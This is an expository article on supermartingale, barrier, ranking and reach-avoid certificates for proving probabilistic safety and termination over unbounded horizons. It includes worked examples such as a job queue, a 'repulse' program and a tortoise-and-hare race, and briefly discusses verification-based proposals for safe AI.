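# Learned supermartingale and barrier certificates as invariants for probabilistic safety without a time limit

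## Why per-step error bounds fail over an unlimited number of steps

Researchers in probabilistic safety verification, a branch of computer science, try to prove that a system that behaves partly at random will probably never do something its designers have ruled out. The system may be a robot's controller, a network protocol or a program that draws random numbers. Many such systems have no scheduled end. A server runs until somebody switches it off, so a guarantee for its first thousand steps does not cover later ones. Since the 2010s, researchers have worked on ways to find certificates for these systems automatically. A certificate is a function of the system's state that satisfies certain inequalities at every state, which proves something about whole runs. The most important kind here is based on the supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is never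 above its present value. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to serve as certificates and used a separate program to check the result.

### States, steps and expected values

The state of a system is everything at a given moment that determines the probabilities of what comes next. For a drone this might be position, velocity and battery charge, and for a program it is the values of the variables. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) represents both kinds of state as a list of real numbers, with an update function that computes the next state from the current one and some fresh randomness. A step is one pass through the endless loop "while true do C od", where C is the code of the update. Loops that can stop also fit this form, because once the loop's condition turns false, the body does nothing and the state never changes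 again. The horizon is the number of steps over which a guarantee holds, and it is unbounded if there is no last step.

A small example is a server with a queue of jobs. In each step it finishes one job with probability 3/4 or receives two new ones with probability 1/4. If the queue empties, the server shuts down permanently. The server has memory for four jobs, so the unsafe set (the states it must never enter) contains every state with five or more jobs.

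The post-expectation of a function V, written X[V](s), is the expected value of V after one step from state s. From three jobs, the queue goes to two with probability 3/4 or to five with probability 1/4. If V is the number of jobs, X[V](3) = 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 5 = 2.75, slightly below the current value of 3. If V is the square of that number, X[V](3) = 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 25 = 9.25, slightly above the current value of 9. Whether V falls or rises in expectation therefore depends on which function is chosen, and much of the difficulty of certification is finding one that falls. If V is 1 on unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, its post-expectation is the probability of being in an unsafe state after the next step, which here is 1/4.

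Repeated use of this operator gives the probability of failing within any number of steps. Write Pₜ(s) for the probability that a run from state s enters the unsafe set within t steps. P₀(s) is 1 if s is already unsafe and 0 if it is not. For longer horizons Abate and colleagues prove a recursion:

- Pₜ₊₁(s) = 1 if s is unsafe;
- Pₜ₊₁(s) = X[Pₜ](s) if s is safe.

Starting from three jobs, the queue has P₁ = 1/4. P₂ is also 1/4, because a queue that has dropped to two jobs cannot overflow in a single step. P₃ is 19/64, or about 0.30. Pₜ never decreases as t grows and cannot exceed 1, so it approaches a limit, which is the probability of ever failing. For the queue, this limit is 19/46, or about 0.41, found by solving four linear equations, one for each state from one job to four. A drone has infinitely many states and no such short list of equations, so one usually settles for an upper bound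 on its probability of ever failing.

### How a per-step bound grows

The obvious way to bound the probability of failure over many steps is to bound it for each step and add the bounds. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each step fails with probability at most ε, the probability of at least one failure in T steps is therefore at most Tε, however the failures depend on one another. The sum is exact if no two failures can occur in the same run, but it can be very loose if failures tend to occur together. For example, if a single defect, present from the start with probability ε, causes every failure, the probability of at least one failure never exceeds ε for any T.

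If failures at different steps are independent and each has probability exactly ε, the probability of failure within T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T, because a safe run must survive every step. For small ε, this is close to 1 − e^(−Tε).

One failure in a million steps looks like a strict standard. For a controller that acts ten times a second it comes to this:

| Running time | Steps | Union bound | Independent failures |
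|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 1 day | 864,000 | 0.864 | 0.58 |
| 1 week | 6,048,000 | above 1 | 0.998 |

The union bound reaches 1 after a million steps, a little under 28 hours, and is uninformative from then on. Better components only postpone this. Cutting ε tenfold makes the bound take ten times as long to reach 1, and keeping it below 1% for one year would require an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

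If the chance of failing in the next step is at most ε > 0 from every safe state, then the chance of failing within T steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T. This holds even without independence, because at least a fraction 1 − ε of the surviving runs survives each further step. The bound cannot be improved using ε alone, because a system that fails with probability exactly ε from every safe state meets it with equality. Such a system eventually fails with probability 1. Any better bound has to use further information about where the system is and where it tends to go.

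Per-step bounds can overestimate the queue's risk of overflow over many steps. Among the safe states, overflow in the next step is most likely from three or four jobs, where its probability is 1/4. With ε = 1/4, the union bound reaches 1 after four steps, and the sharper formula gives 0.94 after ten. The true probability of overflow from three jobs never exceeds 0.41 over any number of steps.

### The same growth inside a program logic

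Proofs about a program's text run into the same arithmetic. A Hoare logic is a set of rules for deriving statements of the form "if Φ holds before the code c runs, then Ψ holds after it", working through the code piece by piece. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, introduced a version for programs that draw random numbers and named it aHL. Each of its judgments carries an index β:

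⊢_β c : Φ ⟹ Ψ

This means that if c starts in any state that satisfies Φ, the probability that it ends in a state violating Ψ is at most β. The formulas Φ and Ψ describe single states, and probability appears only in the index β, so most of the proof can proceed as it would for an ordinary program.

The sequencing rule applies the union bound to two events. If c₁ leads from Φ to Θ with index β₁, and c₂ leads from Θ to Ψ with index β₂, then running c₁ and then c₂ leads from Φ to Ψ with index β₁ + β₂. A conditional whose branches share an index has that same index, because only one branch runs. The loop rule uses an invariant, a formula Φ that one pass through the body preserves except with probability β. If the loop makes at most k passes, Φ still holds at the end except with probability kβ.

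This works well when k is known. In the Sparse Vector algorithm, one of the examples that Barthe and colleagues verify, a program receives Q questions about a private database and reports whether each answer lies above a threshold. To protect the people in the data, it adds random noise once to the threshold and once to each answer, so there are Q + 1 chances of an unusually large error. The proof gives each of them an equal share β/(Q + 1) of the failure budget. Because large values of this noise are exponentially rare, the reports are correct to within a margin proportional to log((Q + 1)/β). With β = 0.01, going from a thousand questions to a million widens the margin by only 60%. But the margin grows without bound as Q increases, so no finite margin works for a program that answers an unlimited number of questions.

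Another of the paper's examples, Online Multiplicative Weights, keeps an artificial copy of the database, answers from the copy where it can, and corrects the copy when an answer is badly off. A potential function of the two databases starts below a known value, never becomes negative, and drops by at least a fixed amount with each correction. This bounds the number of corrections however many questions arrive, so the union bound over the noise in corrected answers needs only that many terms. But the program may still run up to 2Q of the checks that trigger corrections, so the proof as a whole still depends on Q.

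A controller meant to run indefinitely has no maximum number of iterations k. One can write it as a loop that stops only on entering the unsafe set, but a safe run of that loop never stops. The rule bounds the error over the first T iterations by Tβ, but it gives no bound for the run as a whole.

This is only partly a limitation of aHL. *An Assertion-Based Program Logic for Probabilistic Programs* (Barthe, Espitau and colleagues, 2018) presents a richer logic, Ellora, which can reproduce aHL's proofs and also has a loop rule that needs no proof of termination. The invariant in that rule can be a claim such as "the probability of the bad event is at most b". But each pass through the loop must preserve the claim, and a pass that can add β to the probability turns b into b + β. A proof over an unbounded horizon therefore needs a reason why the risk stops accumulating, which a per-step bound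 does not provide. In logics that use weakest pre-expectations to reason about expected values, a function of the state can provide that reason.

### Shrinking the error at every step

Per-step error bounds can have a finite sum over an unlimited number of steps if they shrink fast enough. If step t fails with probability at most εₜ and these bounds sum to δ, then by the union bound the probability of failure over the entire run is at most δ. For example, εₜ = δ/(t(t + 1)) sums to exactly δ. Ellora supports such a proof because its loop rule lets the invariant change from pass to pass, so the invariant can state that the probability of failure after n passes is at most ε₁ + … + εₙ.

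With δ = 0.01, the controller that acts ten times a second may fail with probability at most 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the last step of its first day, and 10⁻¹⁹ in the last step of its first year. A component with a constant failure rate of one in a million per step exceeds its allowance at step 100, ten seconds after the start. Under any other schedule, it would still exceed its allowance at some point, because allowances with a finite sum must eventually drop below any positive constant. If failures are independent, a finite sum is necessary even without the union bound. The probability of surviving forever is then the infinite product of the factors 1 − εₜ, which is positive exactly when the εₜ have a finite sum (as long as every εₜ is below 1).

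Some programs can meet this requirement, such as a learning algorithm that makes its later estimates more reliable by gathering more data in each round. The data needed often grows only with the logarithm of 1/εₜ. But sensors and gearboxes do not become more reliable with age, and neither do neural networks whose weights stay fixed after training.

In the earlier queue example, by contrast, the per-step risks have a finite sum even though the server never improves. The share of runs that can still overflow shrinks as runs empty their queues and shut down. To use this, a proof has to bound the risk by state rather than by time step, as a supermartingale certificate does when its value at the starting state bounds the probability of ever failing.

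### Guarantees for AI systems

Some proposals for making AI safe by proof need bounds that hold over long horizons, since a system that operates for years needs a bound covering all of its steps. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an AI system a quantitative guarantee based on a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves, relative to the model, either the specification or a bound on the chance of violating it. In the paper's example of an imperfect model, which has the form worked out above, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. The British government's research agency ARIA took up the approach in a £59 million programme, but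 by 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it had dropped a planned second round of cyber-physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on letting powerful AI act only through verified "gatekeepers" was less likely than before, and reported a shift of £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, which are to handle supermartingales among other certificates. Proofs have become much easier to produce. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* described how AI agents wrote millions of lines of machine-checked proof about the compiled cryptographic code of the messaging app Signal. World models are further behind, and Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163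 works, warns that accurate prediction alone does not show that a model is safe to rely on.

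## How a supermartingale bounds the probability of ever failing

For the server with the queue, the number of jobs divided by five is an upper bound on the probability of ever overflowing. If the queue starts with three jobs, the bound is 0.6 and the true probability is 0.41. The bound is valid because the number of jobs falls by a quarter of a job per step on average, and because an overflowing queue holds at least five jobs.

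### The certificate

Let V be a function that gives every state a number. V is a safety certificate if it meets three conditions:

- V(s) ≥ 0 at every state s;
- V(s) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state;
- X[V](s) ≤ V(s) at every other state.

The probability that a run from s ever enters the unsafe set is then at most V(s). Abate and colleagues use the rule in this form. If a run may start anywhere in a set of states, the largest value of V on that set bounds this probability for every starting state.

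For the queue, V(n) = n/5 is never negative and is at least 1 when there are five or more jobs. With one to four jobs, its expected next value is (n − 1/4)/5, and with no jobs it stays at 0.

Kushner (1974), in *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, stresses this passage from a local, one-step estimate to a global result.

The rule fails if V can be negative. For example, suppose a walk on the integers starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 with equal probability, and every integer from 1 upwards is unsafe. The function V(x) = x keeps the same expected value at every step and is at least 1 on the unsafe set. Since V(0) = 0, the rule would give a failure probability of 0, but the walk reaches 1 with probability 1. If we stop the walk there, its average position stays at 0 at every finite time only because the few runs that have not yet reached 1 are, on average, far below 0.

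### A proof from Ville's inequality

We freeze a run from s when it enters the unsafe set and write Mₜ for the value of V at time t along the frozen run. Before the freeze, the third condition keeps the expected next value at or below the current one, and afterwards the value never changes. So Mₜ is a non-negative supermartingale that starts at V(s).

By Ville's inequality, the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches a level λ > 0 is at most E[M₀]/λ, where E[M₀] is its expected starting value. Every run that fails freezes at a state where V is at least 1, so taking λ = 1 shows that the probability of failure is at most V(s).

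The inequality itself has a short proof, which *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) sketches:

1. Choose a last step m. Follow the process until it first reaches λ, or until step m if it has not done so by then.
2. The expected value at that moment is at most E[M₀]. Freezing the process at λ leaves it a supermartingale, and none of the m steps can raise its expected value.
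3. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with expected value at most E[M₀] is λ or more with probability at most E[M₀]/λ. If the probability were higher, those cases alone would push the average above E[M₀].
4. The probability of reaching λ within m steps is therefore at most E[M₀]/λ. This holds for every m, and the bound does not contain m, so it also holds for the probability of ever reaching λ.

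Markov's inequality alone bounds the chance that Mₜ is at least 1 at one chosen time. Applying it separately at each of T steps and adding the results would give a bound of T × V(s), which grows with T as the union bound does. Stopping the process the first time Mₜ reaches 1 or more removes the factor T.

Kushner compares a supermartingale to a player's fortunes in an unfair game. Suppose a gambler starts with 60 cents, cannot borrow, and can only make bets that are fair or unfavorable. The gambler's chance of ever having a dollar is at most 60%, because if it were higher, quitting as soon as they had a dollar would make a profit on average.

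The third condition has to hold only at safe states where V is below 1, because nothing that happens after V reaches 1 affects the bound. Kushner also gives this local version. Capping V at 1 gives another certificate, which helps when the starting state is random. If half the runs start where V is 0.1 and half where it is 3, the average of V is 1.55, which gives no useful bound. The average of the capped function is 0.55, so the probability of failure is at most 0.55. *The extended Ville's inequality for nonintegrable nonnegative supermartingales* (2023) makes a similar improvement to Ville's inequality in general, and extends it to processes whose expected starting value is infinite.

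### A proof from fixed points

The recursion for Pₜ, the probability of failing within t steps, leads to the same rule without any theorem about supermartingales. Write Φ (unrelated to the formulas Φ in the program logic above) for the operation that turns a function V into a new function Φ(V):

- Φ(V)(s) = 1 if s is unsafe;
- Φ(V)(s) = X[V](s) if s is safe.

The recursion is then Pₜ₊₁ = Φ(Pₜ), with P₀ = Φ(0), where 0 is the function that is zero everywhere. Applying Φ repeatedly to this function gives P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, which increase towards P, the probability of ever failing.

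The second and third conditions on a certificate amount to Φ(V) ≤ V at every state. Φ also preserves order: if U ≤ V everywhere, then Φ(U) ≤ Φ(V) everywhere, because an average of larger numbers is larger. These two facts are enough:

- 0 ≤ V, because V is non-negative;
- P₀ = Φ(0) ≤ Φ(V) ≤ V;
- P₁ = Φ(P₀) ≤ Φ(V) ≤ V, and so on for every t.

Since no Pₜ ever exceeds V, their limit P cannot exceed it either.

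P is also a fixed point of Φ, meaning Φ(P) = P, because the chance of ever failing from a safe state is the average of the chances from the possible next states. Any other non-negative fixed point U satisfies Φ(U) ≤ U, so P ≤ U by the argument just given, and P is the least fixed point. It is usually not the only one, since the constant function 1 is a fixed point for every system. More generally, by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, the least fixed point of an order-preserving operation Φ is the smallest function V that satisfies Φ(V) ≤ V.

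*Ranking and Repulsing Supermartingales for Reachability in Probabilistic Programs* (Takisaka, Oyabu and colleagues, 2018) bases its account of such certificates on this idea instead of on probability inequalities. It also allows programs to contain choices with no probabilities attached, such as input from an unknown user. If the post-expectation takes the largest value over the available choices, V(s) bounds the probability of failure under the worst way of making them. If it takes the smallest value instead, then for any margin above zero, some way of choosing keeps the probability of failure to at most V(s) plus that margin.

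### The true probability is itself a certificate

P meets all three conditions because it is non-negative, equals 1 on the unsafe set, and satisfies X[P](s) = P(s) elsewhere. So in principle the rule can give an exact bound for every system, with P as the certificate.

Not every rule of this kind has that property. Takisaka and colleagues compare it with an earlier rule, which requires a function to fall by at least a fixed ε in expectation at each step and never to jump by more than a fixed distance. They construct a program that fails with probability exactly 1/2, yet no function that satisfies the earlier rule can prove even that this probability is below 1.

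Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, work through a case where the exact certificate has a formula. A gambler's fortune rises by 1 with probability 0.51 and falls by 1 with probability 0.49, until it hits 0 and stays there. Let the unsafe event be reaching some number y. From x, its probability is

V(x) = (1 − q^x) / (1 − q^y), with q = 49/51.

The third condition holds because 0.51 × q^(x+1) + 0.49 × q^(x−1) = q^x × (0.49 + 0.51) = q^x, so the expected value of V after a step equals its current value. From x = 10 with y = 50, the bound is 0.38. The fortune cannot serve as a certificate because it rises towards the unsafe number by an average of 0.02 per step. V can, because its graph flattens as x grows, so a step up raises V by less than a step down lowers it.

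Knowing that a certificate exists is of limited help in practice, because P is the unknown quantity the certificate was meant to bound. For most systems P has no convenient formula, so a search has to use some family of simpler functions. Takisaka and colleagues measured how much this can weaken the bound, using a program that searched for linear certificates. On one benchmark with a true probability of about 0.116, it returned a bound of 0.505. On another, with a true probability of 1/3, it found no useful bound, although the older rule did establish that failure was not certain. If the true probability is 1, no family contains a useful certificate.

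### A program worked by hand

Abate and colleagues illustrate their method with a small program called "repulse". At each step while x is above 0, the program asserts that x is at most 10, then lowers x by 2 or raises it by 1 with equal chance. The program fails if the assertion is false. On average x falls by 1/2 per step, away from the failure threshold. If x starts as a whole number from 1 to 10, every run that ends either stops safely at 0 or −1 or fails at 11.

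The simplest certificate to try is a straight line. The lowest one that works for these starts is V(x) = (x + 1)/12, which is 0 at −1 and 1 at 11. Its expected value falls by 1/24 per step. It bounds the probability of ever failing by 0.917 from x = 10 and 0.167 from x = 1. Any sloping line is negative somewhere, so one must either show separately that runs never get there or replace the negative values with zero. Abate and colleagues restrict their linear certificate to x > −2. Their neural networks need no restriction because they cannot output negative numbers.

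The chance of climbing all the way to 11 should shrink by a roughly constant factor for each unit of distance, which suggests an exponential, V(x) = r^(x−11) with r > 1. This is positive everywhere, and at least 1 from 11 upwards. The third condition at states 1 to 10 is

½ r^(x−13) + ½ r^(x−10) ≤ r^(x−11).

Multiplying by 2 and dividing by r^(x−13) gives r³ − 2r² + 1 ≤ 0. The position x no longer appears, so this one inequality covers every state where the loop runs. When x ≤ 0, the program has stopped, so V does not change.

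The cubic factors as (r − 1)(r² − r − 1), so its roots are 1, about −0.618, and the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618. At r = 1 the certificate is the constant 1, which is valid but useless, and at r ≈ −0.618 the function alternates in sign, which leaves the golden ratio as the useful root. Every r between 1 and 1.618 also gives a valid certificate, but the condition fails for r above 1.618. Within the valid range, a larger r gives a smaller bound for x below 11. From x = 10, the bound is 0.667 with r = 1.5 and 0.618 with r = 1.618.

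Kushner recommends the same tactic for control systems in *Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls*, which is to find the largest n for which Vⁿ still satisfies the decrease condition. The bound on the probability of reaching level λ then improves from V(s)/λ to (V(s)/λ)ⁿ.

This program is simple enough to solve exactly. Write P(x) for the probability of failure from x. Then P(−1) = P(0) = 0, P(11) = 1, and between them P(x) = ½P(x − 2) + ½P(x + 1), which rearranges to

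P(x + 1) = 2P(x) − P(x − 2).

Starting from an unknown P(1) = c, the values from x = 1 to x = 11 are c times 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 20, 33, 54, 88, 143 and 232. Each multiplier is one less than a Fibonacci number. Since P(11) must be 1, c is 1/232, and

P(x) = (F(x + 2) − 1)/232,

where F(1) = F(2) = 1 and each later Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it. The ratio of successive Fibonacci numbers approaches the golden ratio, which explains why the exponential fits so well near the top.

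| Start | Straight line | Exponential | Lowered exponential | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.167 | 0.0081 | 0.0050 | 0.0043 |
| x = 5 | 0.500 | 0.0557 | 0.0528 | 0.0517 |
| x = 10 | 0.917 | 0.6180 | 0.6168 | 0.6164 |

Each bound exceeds the exact answer because V is still positive where safe runs end. With r at the golden ratio, the expected value of V stays the same at every step, so V(x) equals the expected value of V where the run ends. Runs that fail end at 11, where V is 1. Safe runs end at 0 or −1, where V is 0.0050 or 0.0031 even though they can no longer fail. These values add only 0.0017 to the bound from x = 10, but they make up almost half of the bound from x = 1. Subtracting a constant to make the function 0 at −1, then rescaling it to 1 at 11, gives (r^x − r^(−1))/(r^11 − r^(−1)), the lowered exponential in the table. This function has to be set to zero below −1.

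The straight line's bound is also loose because the line's expected value falls by more at each step than the decrease condition requires. This excess, called slack, is 1/24 per step, and a run from x = 10 lasts 6.7 steps on average, so slack adds 0.280 to the bound. Runs that stop at 0 add another 0.020. Together with the true probability of 0.616, these give the line's bound of 0.917.

The exponential also shows why the word "least" matters in the fixed-point characterisation. Both the exponential capped at 1 and the constant 1 satisfy Φ(V) = V at every whole number, so solving this equation does not by itself give the probability of failure. One must also require V to be 0 where the program has stopped safely.

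These figures assume that x starts at a whole number. From x = 9.5, one step up leads to 10.5, which violates the assertion even though r^(x−11) is below 1 there. For fractional starts the exponential must be r^(x−10), which multiplies every bound by 1.618 and makes the bound at x = 10 equal to 1, which is uninformative.

### From gambling to barrier certificates

Jean Ville proved the inequality in 1939, in work on the foundations of probability. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) credits him with the first definition of what statisticians now call a test martingale, a gambler's wealth that starts at 1, never becomes negative and stays constant in expectation. The inequality can be exact for processes that move continuously. In discrete time a process may jump past the level, as the queue does when it goes from four jobs to six and V lands on 1.2. This loosens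 the bound, though the paper describes the loss as small in practice. Because the inequality holds at all times at once, it also suits tests that run indefinitely. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) uses it to limit the chance that a monitor of a deployed system will ever raise a false alarm.

Kushner brought the idea into control theory in the 1960s, starting from Lyapunov functions, which engineers used to prove that a system without noise settles down. With noise, V may rise along some runs, so Kushner required only that it fall in expectation, and bounded the probability that V climbs to a given level before the system reaches its target. In the report on feedback controls, Kushner also uses the bound to design controls. One example fixes an acceptable probability δ that V ever climbs from ε to λ, finds the power n for which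 (ε/λ)ⁿ = δ, and looks for the smallest control force that makes Vⁿ fall in expectation.

In Kushner's version, the unsafe sets are level sets of V. Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas instead started from given sets of initial and unsafe states in *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004), and had a computer search for a function to separate them. *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (Prajna, 2005) gives the conditions for continuous-time systems. A barrier certificate B is non-negative, at least 1 on the unsafe set and at most γ on the initial set, and its expected rate of change is never positive. As above, the proof freezes the run and applies the supermartingale inequality, which bounds the probability of failure by γ. However, Prajna also freezes the run when it leaves a bounded region chosen in advance, so the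 bound does not count failures after that.

If polynomials describe the system and its sets, convex optimisation can find a polynomial B and make γ as small as the chosen degree allows. Prajna presents this as the first computational method to give a verifiable upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe set for such systems. A higher degree can tighten the bound but makes the optimisation problem larger.

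## What barrier, Lyapunov and ranking functions each prove

A barrier function only bounds the probability that a system reaches an unsafe state. It does not show that a server ever finishes its queue or that a car ever arrives. A system that does nothing often gets the best bound. For example, a server that accepts no jobs never overflows, and the function that is 1 on unsafe states and 0 everywhere else is a barrier function that proves its probability of failure is 0.

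A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens. In *Termination Analysis of Probabilistic Programs with Martingales*, Chatterjee, Fu and Novotný describe termination as the fundamental liveness property of programs. Proving liveness requires a function that keeps decreasing, whereas a barrier function only has to avoid increasing.

The table gives the conditions for four kinds of certificate. In each case V is non-negative, s₀ is the starting state and d is a fixed positive number.

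| Certificate | Conditions on V | Property proved | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | V ≥ 1 on unsafe states; X[V] ≤ V elsewhere | The run avoids unsafe states | Probability of ever failing ≤ V(s₀) |
| Ranking supermartingale | X[V] ≤ V − d outside the target | The run reaches the target with probability 1 | Expected number of steps ≤ V(s₀)/d |
| Stochastic Lyapunov function | V = 0 in the resting region; V > 0 and X[V] < V outside it | The run converges to the region with probability 1 | None on time |
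| Reach-avoid supermartingale | V ≤ 1 on starting states; V ≥ 1/(1 − p) on unsafe states; X[V] ≤ V − d outside the target wherever V < 1/(1 − p) | The run reaches the target before any unsafe state | Probability ≥ p |

### Certain and probable safety

Barrier functions also come in a stricter form that rules out failure altogether. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses both forms for neural-network controllers with noisy sensors. The stricter function B, which may be negative, is at most 0 on starting states and above 0 on unsafe ones. Its next value is at most (1 − λ) times its current value under every possible disturbance, for some fixed λ above 0 and at most 1. B therefore stays at or below 0 from any starting state, so the run never enters the unsafe set.

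Such a function may not exist once the noise is large enough. If Zhi and colleagues can't find one, they search for an ordinary barrier function. If the resulting guarantee is too weak to be useful, they compute bounds for a finite horizon.

### Reaching a target

*Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales* (Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan, 2013) introduced ranking supermartingales to prove that programs terminate. In one example, a tortoise starts 30 units ahead of a hare. In each step the tortoise moves 1 unit, and with probability 1/2 the hare jumps a random distance between 0 and 10 units. The program stops when the hare is ahead. It could run forever, since the hare might never jump, but on average the hare gains 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 units per step.

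The tortoise's lead is negative at the end of the race, so it must be adjusted to serve as a certificate. The hare can finish at most 9 units ahead, so V = lead + 9 is never negative. V starts at 39 and falls by 1.5 per step in expectation.

To turn this into a bound on time, let T be the number of steps until a run reaches its target, and freeze the run there. Every step before that lowers the expected value of V by at least d. By time n the run has taken min(T, n) such steps, so

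0 ≤ E[V at time n] ≤ V(s₀) − d × E[min(T, n)].

Rearranging gives E[min(T, n)] ≤ V(s₀)/d for every n, and letting n go to infinity gives E[T] ≤ V(s₀)/d. So T is finite with probability 1, because otherwise its expected value would be infinite.

The race therefore lasts at most 39/1.5 = 26 steps on average. It also lasts at least 20 on average, since the hare has to make up 30 units at an average of 1.5 per step. The number of jobs in the queue falls by an average of 1/4 per step, so a queue that starts with three jobs empties or overflows after at most 12 steps on average.

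Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan's own proof adds d back to V for each step taken, which gives another supermartingale, and uses a convergence theorem to show that the program stops with probability 1. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, state the bound on expected time for control systems, together with two bounds on the chance of a long run. Markov's inequality gives P(T ≥ t) ≤ V(s₀)/(dt). The other bound shrinks exponentially in t, for systems whose steps have limited size. If V changes by at most c in any step, it is

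P(T ≥ t) ≤ exp(d × V(s₀)/(c + d)²) × exp(−t × d²/(2(c + d)²)).

In the race, c is 9. The chance that it lasts 1,000 steps or more is at most 0.026 by the first bound and about 0.00006 by the second.

Some programs stop with probability 1 but have no ranking supermartingale. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan give the example of a counter that starts at 10, moves up or down by 1 with equal probability, and stops when it becomes negative. A ranking supermartingale can exist only if the expected running time is finite, and this counter's is infinite. If the counter is slightly more likely to move down than up, its value falls by a fixed amount per step on average, so the value can serve as a ranking supermartingale.

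### A failure budget without a limit on iterations

The loop rule of the program logic aHL requires a maximum number of passes, and the race has none. A ranking supermartingale lets us use the expected number of passes instead.

Suppose that each pass fails with probability at most ε, whatever came before. Pass t can fail only if the loop gets that far, which has probability P(T ≥ t). By the union bound,

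P(any failure) ≤ ε × P(T ≥ 1) + ε × P(T ≥ 2) + … = ε × E[T] ≤ ε × V(s₀)/d.

The probabilities add up to E[T] because a run with T passes counts towards exactly T of them.

For example, suppose each pass of the race program has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of corrupting the computer's memory. The chance of corruption during a race is then at most 26/10,000, or 0.26%. Another method is to choose a cut-off k, allow kε for failures up to that point, and add the chance that the race lasts longer. With the exponential bound above, the best cut-off is about 505 steps, which gives a total of 6%, more than twenty times as high.

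The risk must be at most ε in every pass the program makes, including those late in unusually long runs. Bounding the average risk over all runs is not enough, because failures could be concentrated in the long ones. The decrease condition must also hold for the program as it runs in practice, including any faults.

The same result follows from the rule for barrier functions. Let W be εV/d until a failure occurs and 1 afterwards. In each pass, the possibility of failure adds at most ε to the expected value of W, and the fall in V removes at least ε. The expected value of W therefore never rises, so W's starting value bounds the probability of failure. Multiplying a ranking supermartingale by ε/d turns it into a barrier function for faults of this kind.

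This explains why risk stops accumulating in a loop that finishes. It gives no bound for a controller that runs forever with the same risk at every step, because the expected number of steps is infinite.

### Settling down

Control engineers often want a system to settle near a resting state, such as a pendulum's upright position. Lechner and colleagues call a region stable if the system converges to it with probability 1 from every starting state and can never leave once inside.

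Without noise, a run that starts where a Lyapunov function V is at most 5 stays there. Noise can push V above 5, but Kushner's bound limits the probability of this.

Since V cannot go below 0, its expected falls over an entire run add up to at most V(s₀). The expected fall per step therefore shrinks to zero along almost every run. If the state space is closed and bounded, and the expected fall depends continuously on the state, this can happen only as the run approaches the resting region, so almost every run converges to that region.

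On an unbounded state space these conditions are not enough. Suppose a system rests at 0 and moves from any x ≥ 1 to x + 1. The function that is 0 at rest and 1 + 1/x elsewhere decreases with every move, yet the system moves away from rest forever.

A Lyapunov function can also prove convergence to a state that the system never reaches. If a system halves its distance from 0 at every step, the distance is a Lyapunov function. No ranking supermartingale exists for the target 0, because the system never reaches 0 from any other point. One exists if the target is a small interval around 0.

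Lechner and colleagues use ranking supermartingales to prove stability for this kind of enlarged target. Ranking supermartingales also bound the time to arrival, and they don't require V to be exactly 0 throughout the resting region, which is awkward to impose on a neural network. The method worked for neural controllers of a noisy pendulum and another two-dimensional system. However, the certificate proves only that the system reaches the region. Lechner and colleagues assume that it cannot leave afterwards.

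### Reaching a target safely

A ranking supermartingale does not rule out that the system enters an unsafe state before it reaches the target. A self-driving car, for example, has to stay in its lane as well as reach its destination. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and introduces reach-avoid supermartingales, which prove both properties with one function.

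With p = 0.9, for example, V starts at 1 or less and is at least 10 on unsafe states. To prove the guarantee, we stop the run as soon as it reaches the target or V reaches 10. By Ville's inequality, V ever reaches 10 with probability at most 1/10. The run cannot continue forever without either happening, because V would keep falling by d per step in expectation, and V cannot become negative. So with probability at least 0.9, the run reaches the target without first entering the unsafe set.

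For the queue starting with three jobs, V = n/3 works. It starts at 1, is at least 5/3 when the queue overflows and falls by 1/12 per step on average. Setting 1/(1 − p) = 5/3 gives p = 0.4, so the server empties its queue without overflowing with probability at least 0.4. The exact probability is 27/46, or about 0.59.

The conditions reduce to those of a barrier function, apart from the scale of V, when there is no target and d = 0. They reduce to those of a ranking supermartingale when there are no unsafe states. If there are unsafe states, the method cannot prove p = 1, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite.

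Žikelić and colleagues compared their method with one that first finds a ranking supermartingale and then derives a safety bound from its values on starting and unsafe states. They built this alternative themselves because no earlier method gave reach-avoid guarantees over an unbounded horizon for such systems. For a noisy pendulum, the highest probability they could verify was 92.1% with a reach-avoid supermartingale and 47.9% with the alternative. For a two-dimensional linear system with limited controls, the figures were 93.3% and 83.4%. In a task with two obstacles to avoid, their method verified 90.4% and the alternative failed. A function chosen only to decrease towards a target need not be high on unsafe states, so its safety bound can be poor.

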